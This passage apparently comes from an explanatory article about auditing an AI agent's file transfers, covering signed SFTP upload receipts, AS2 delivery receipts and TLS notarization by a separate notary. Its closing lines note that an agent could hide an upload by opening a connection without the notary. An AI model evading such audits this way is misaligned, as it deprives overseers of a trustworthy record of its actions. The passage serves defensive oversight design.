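Sello's software doesn't solve this directly, because it expects a signed token with each call, and SFTP logins normally use passwords or keys. The partner could instead add a small program that signs a receipt after each completed upload. The receipt should contain the account, the path, the size, a hash of the file and the SSH session identifier. The company could use the hash to show which file arrived, and the session identifier to match the receipt to its own SFTP client's log.

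Businesses have used signed delivery receipts for years in AS2, a protocol for exchanging documents such as orders and invoices. The receiver can return a signed message containing a hash of what it received. If the company treats a payroll transfer as unfinished until this receipt arrives, it will notice the same day if its partner doesn't send one.

Some services will never agree to sign. For HTTPS connections, *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes an alternative that requires no changes to the service. A separate notary helps run the TLS session. The client and the notary can complete the session only by working together, but only the client can read the data. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation, and the client can later reveal selected parts as proof of what the service returned.

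The auditor has to trust that the notary isn't colluding with the client. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), proving large parts of a conversation can require a prohibitive amount of computation when an intermediary builds the agent's requests. That could make the method impractical for all 2,000,000 bytes of payroll.csv, though not for a short reply confirming delivery. An agent could also hide an upload by opening an ordinary connection without the notary.
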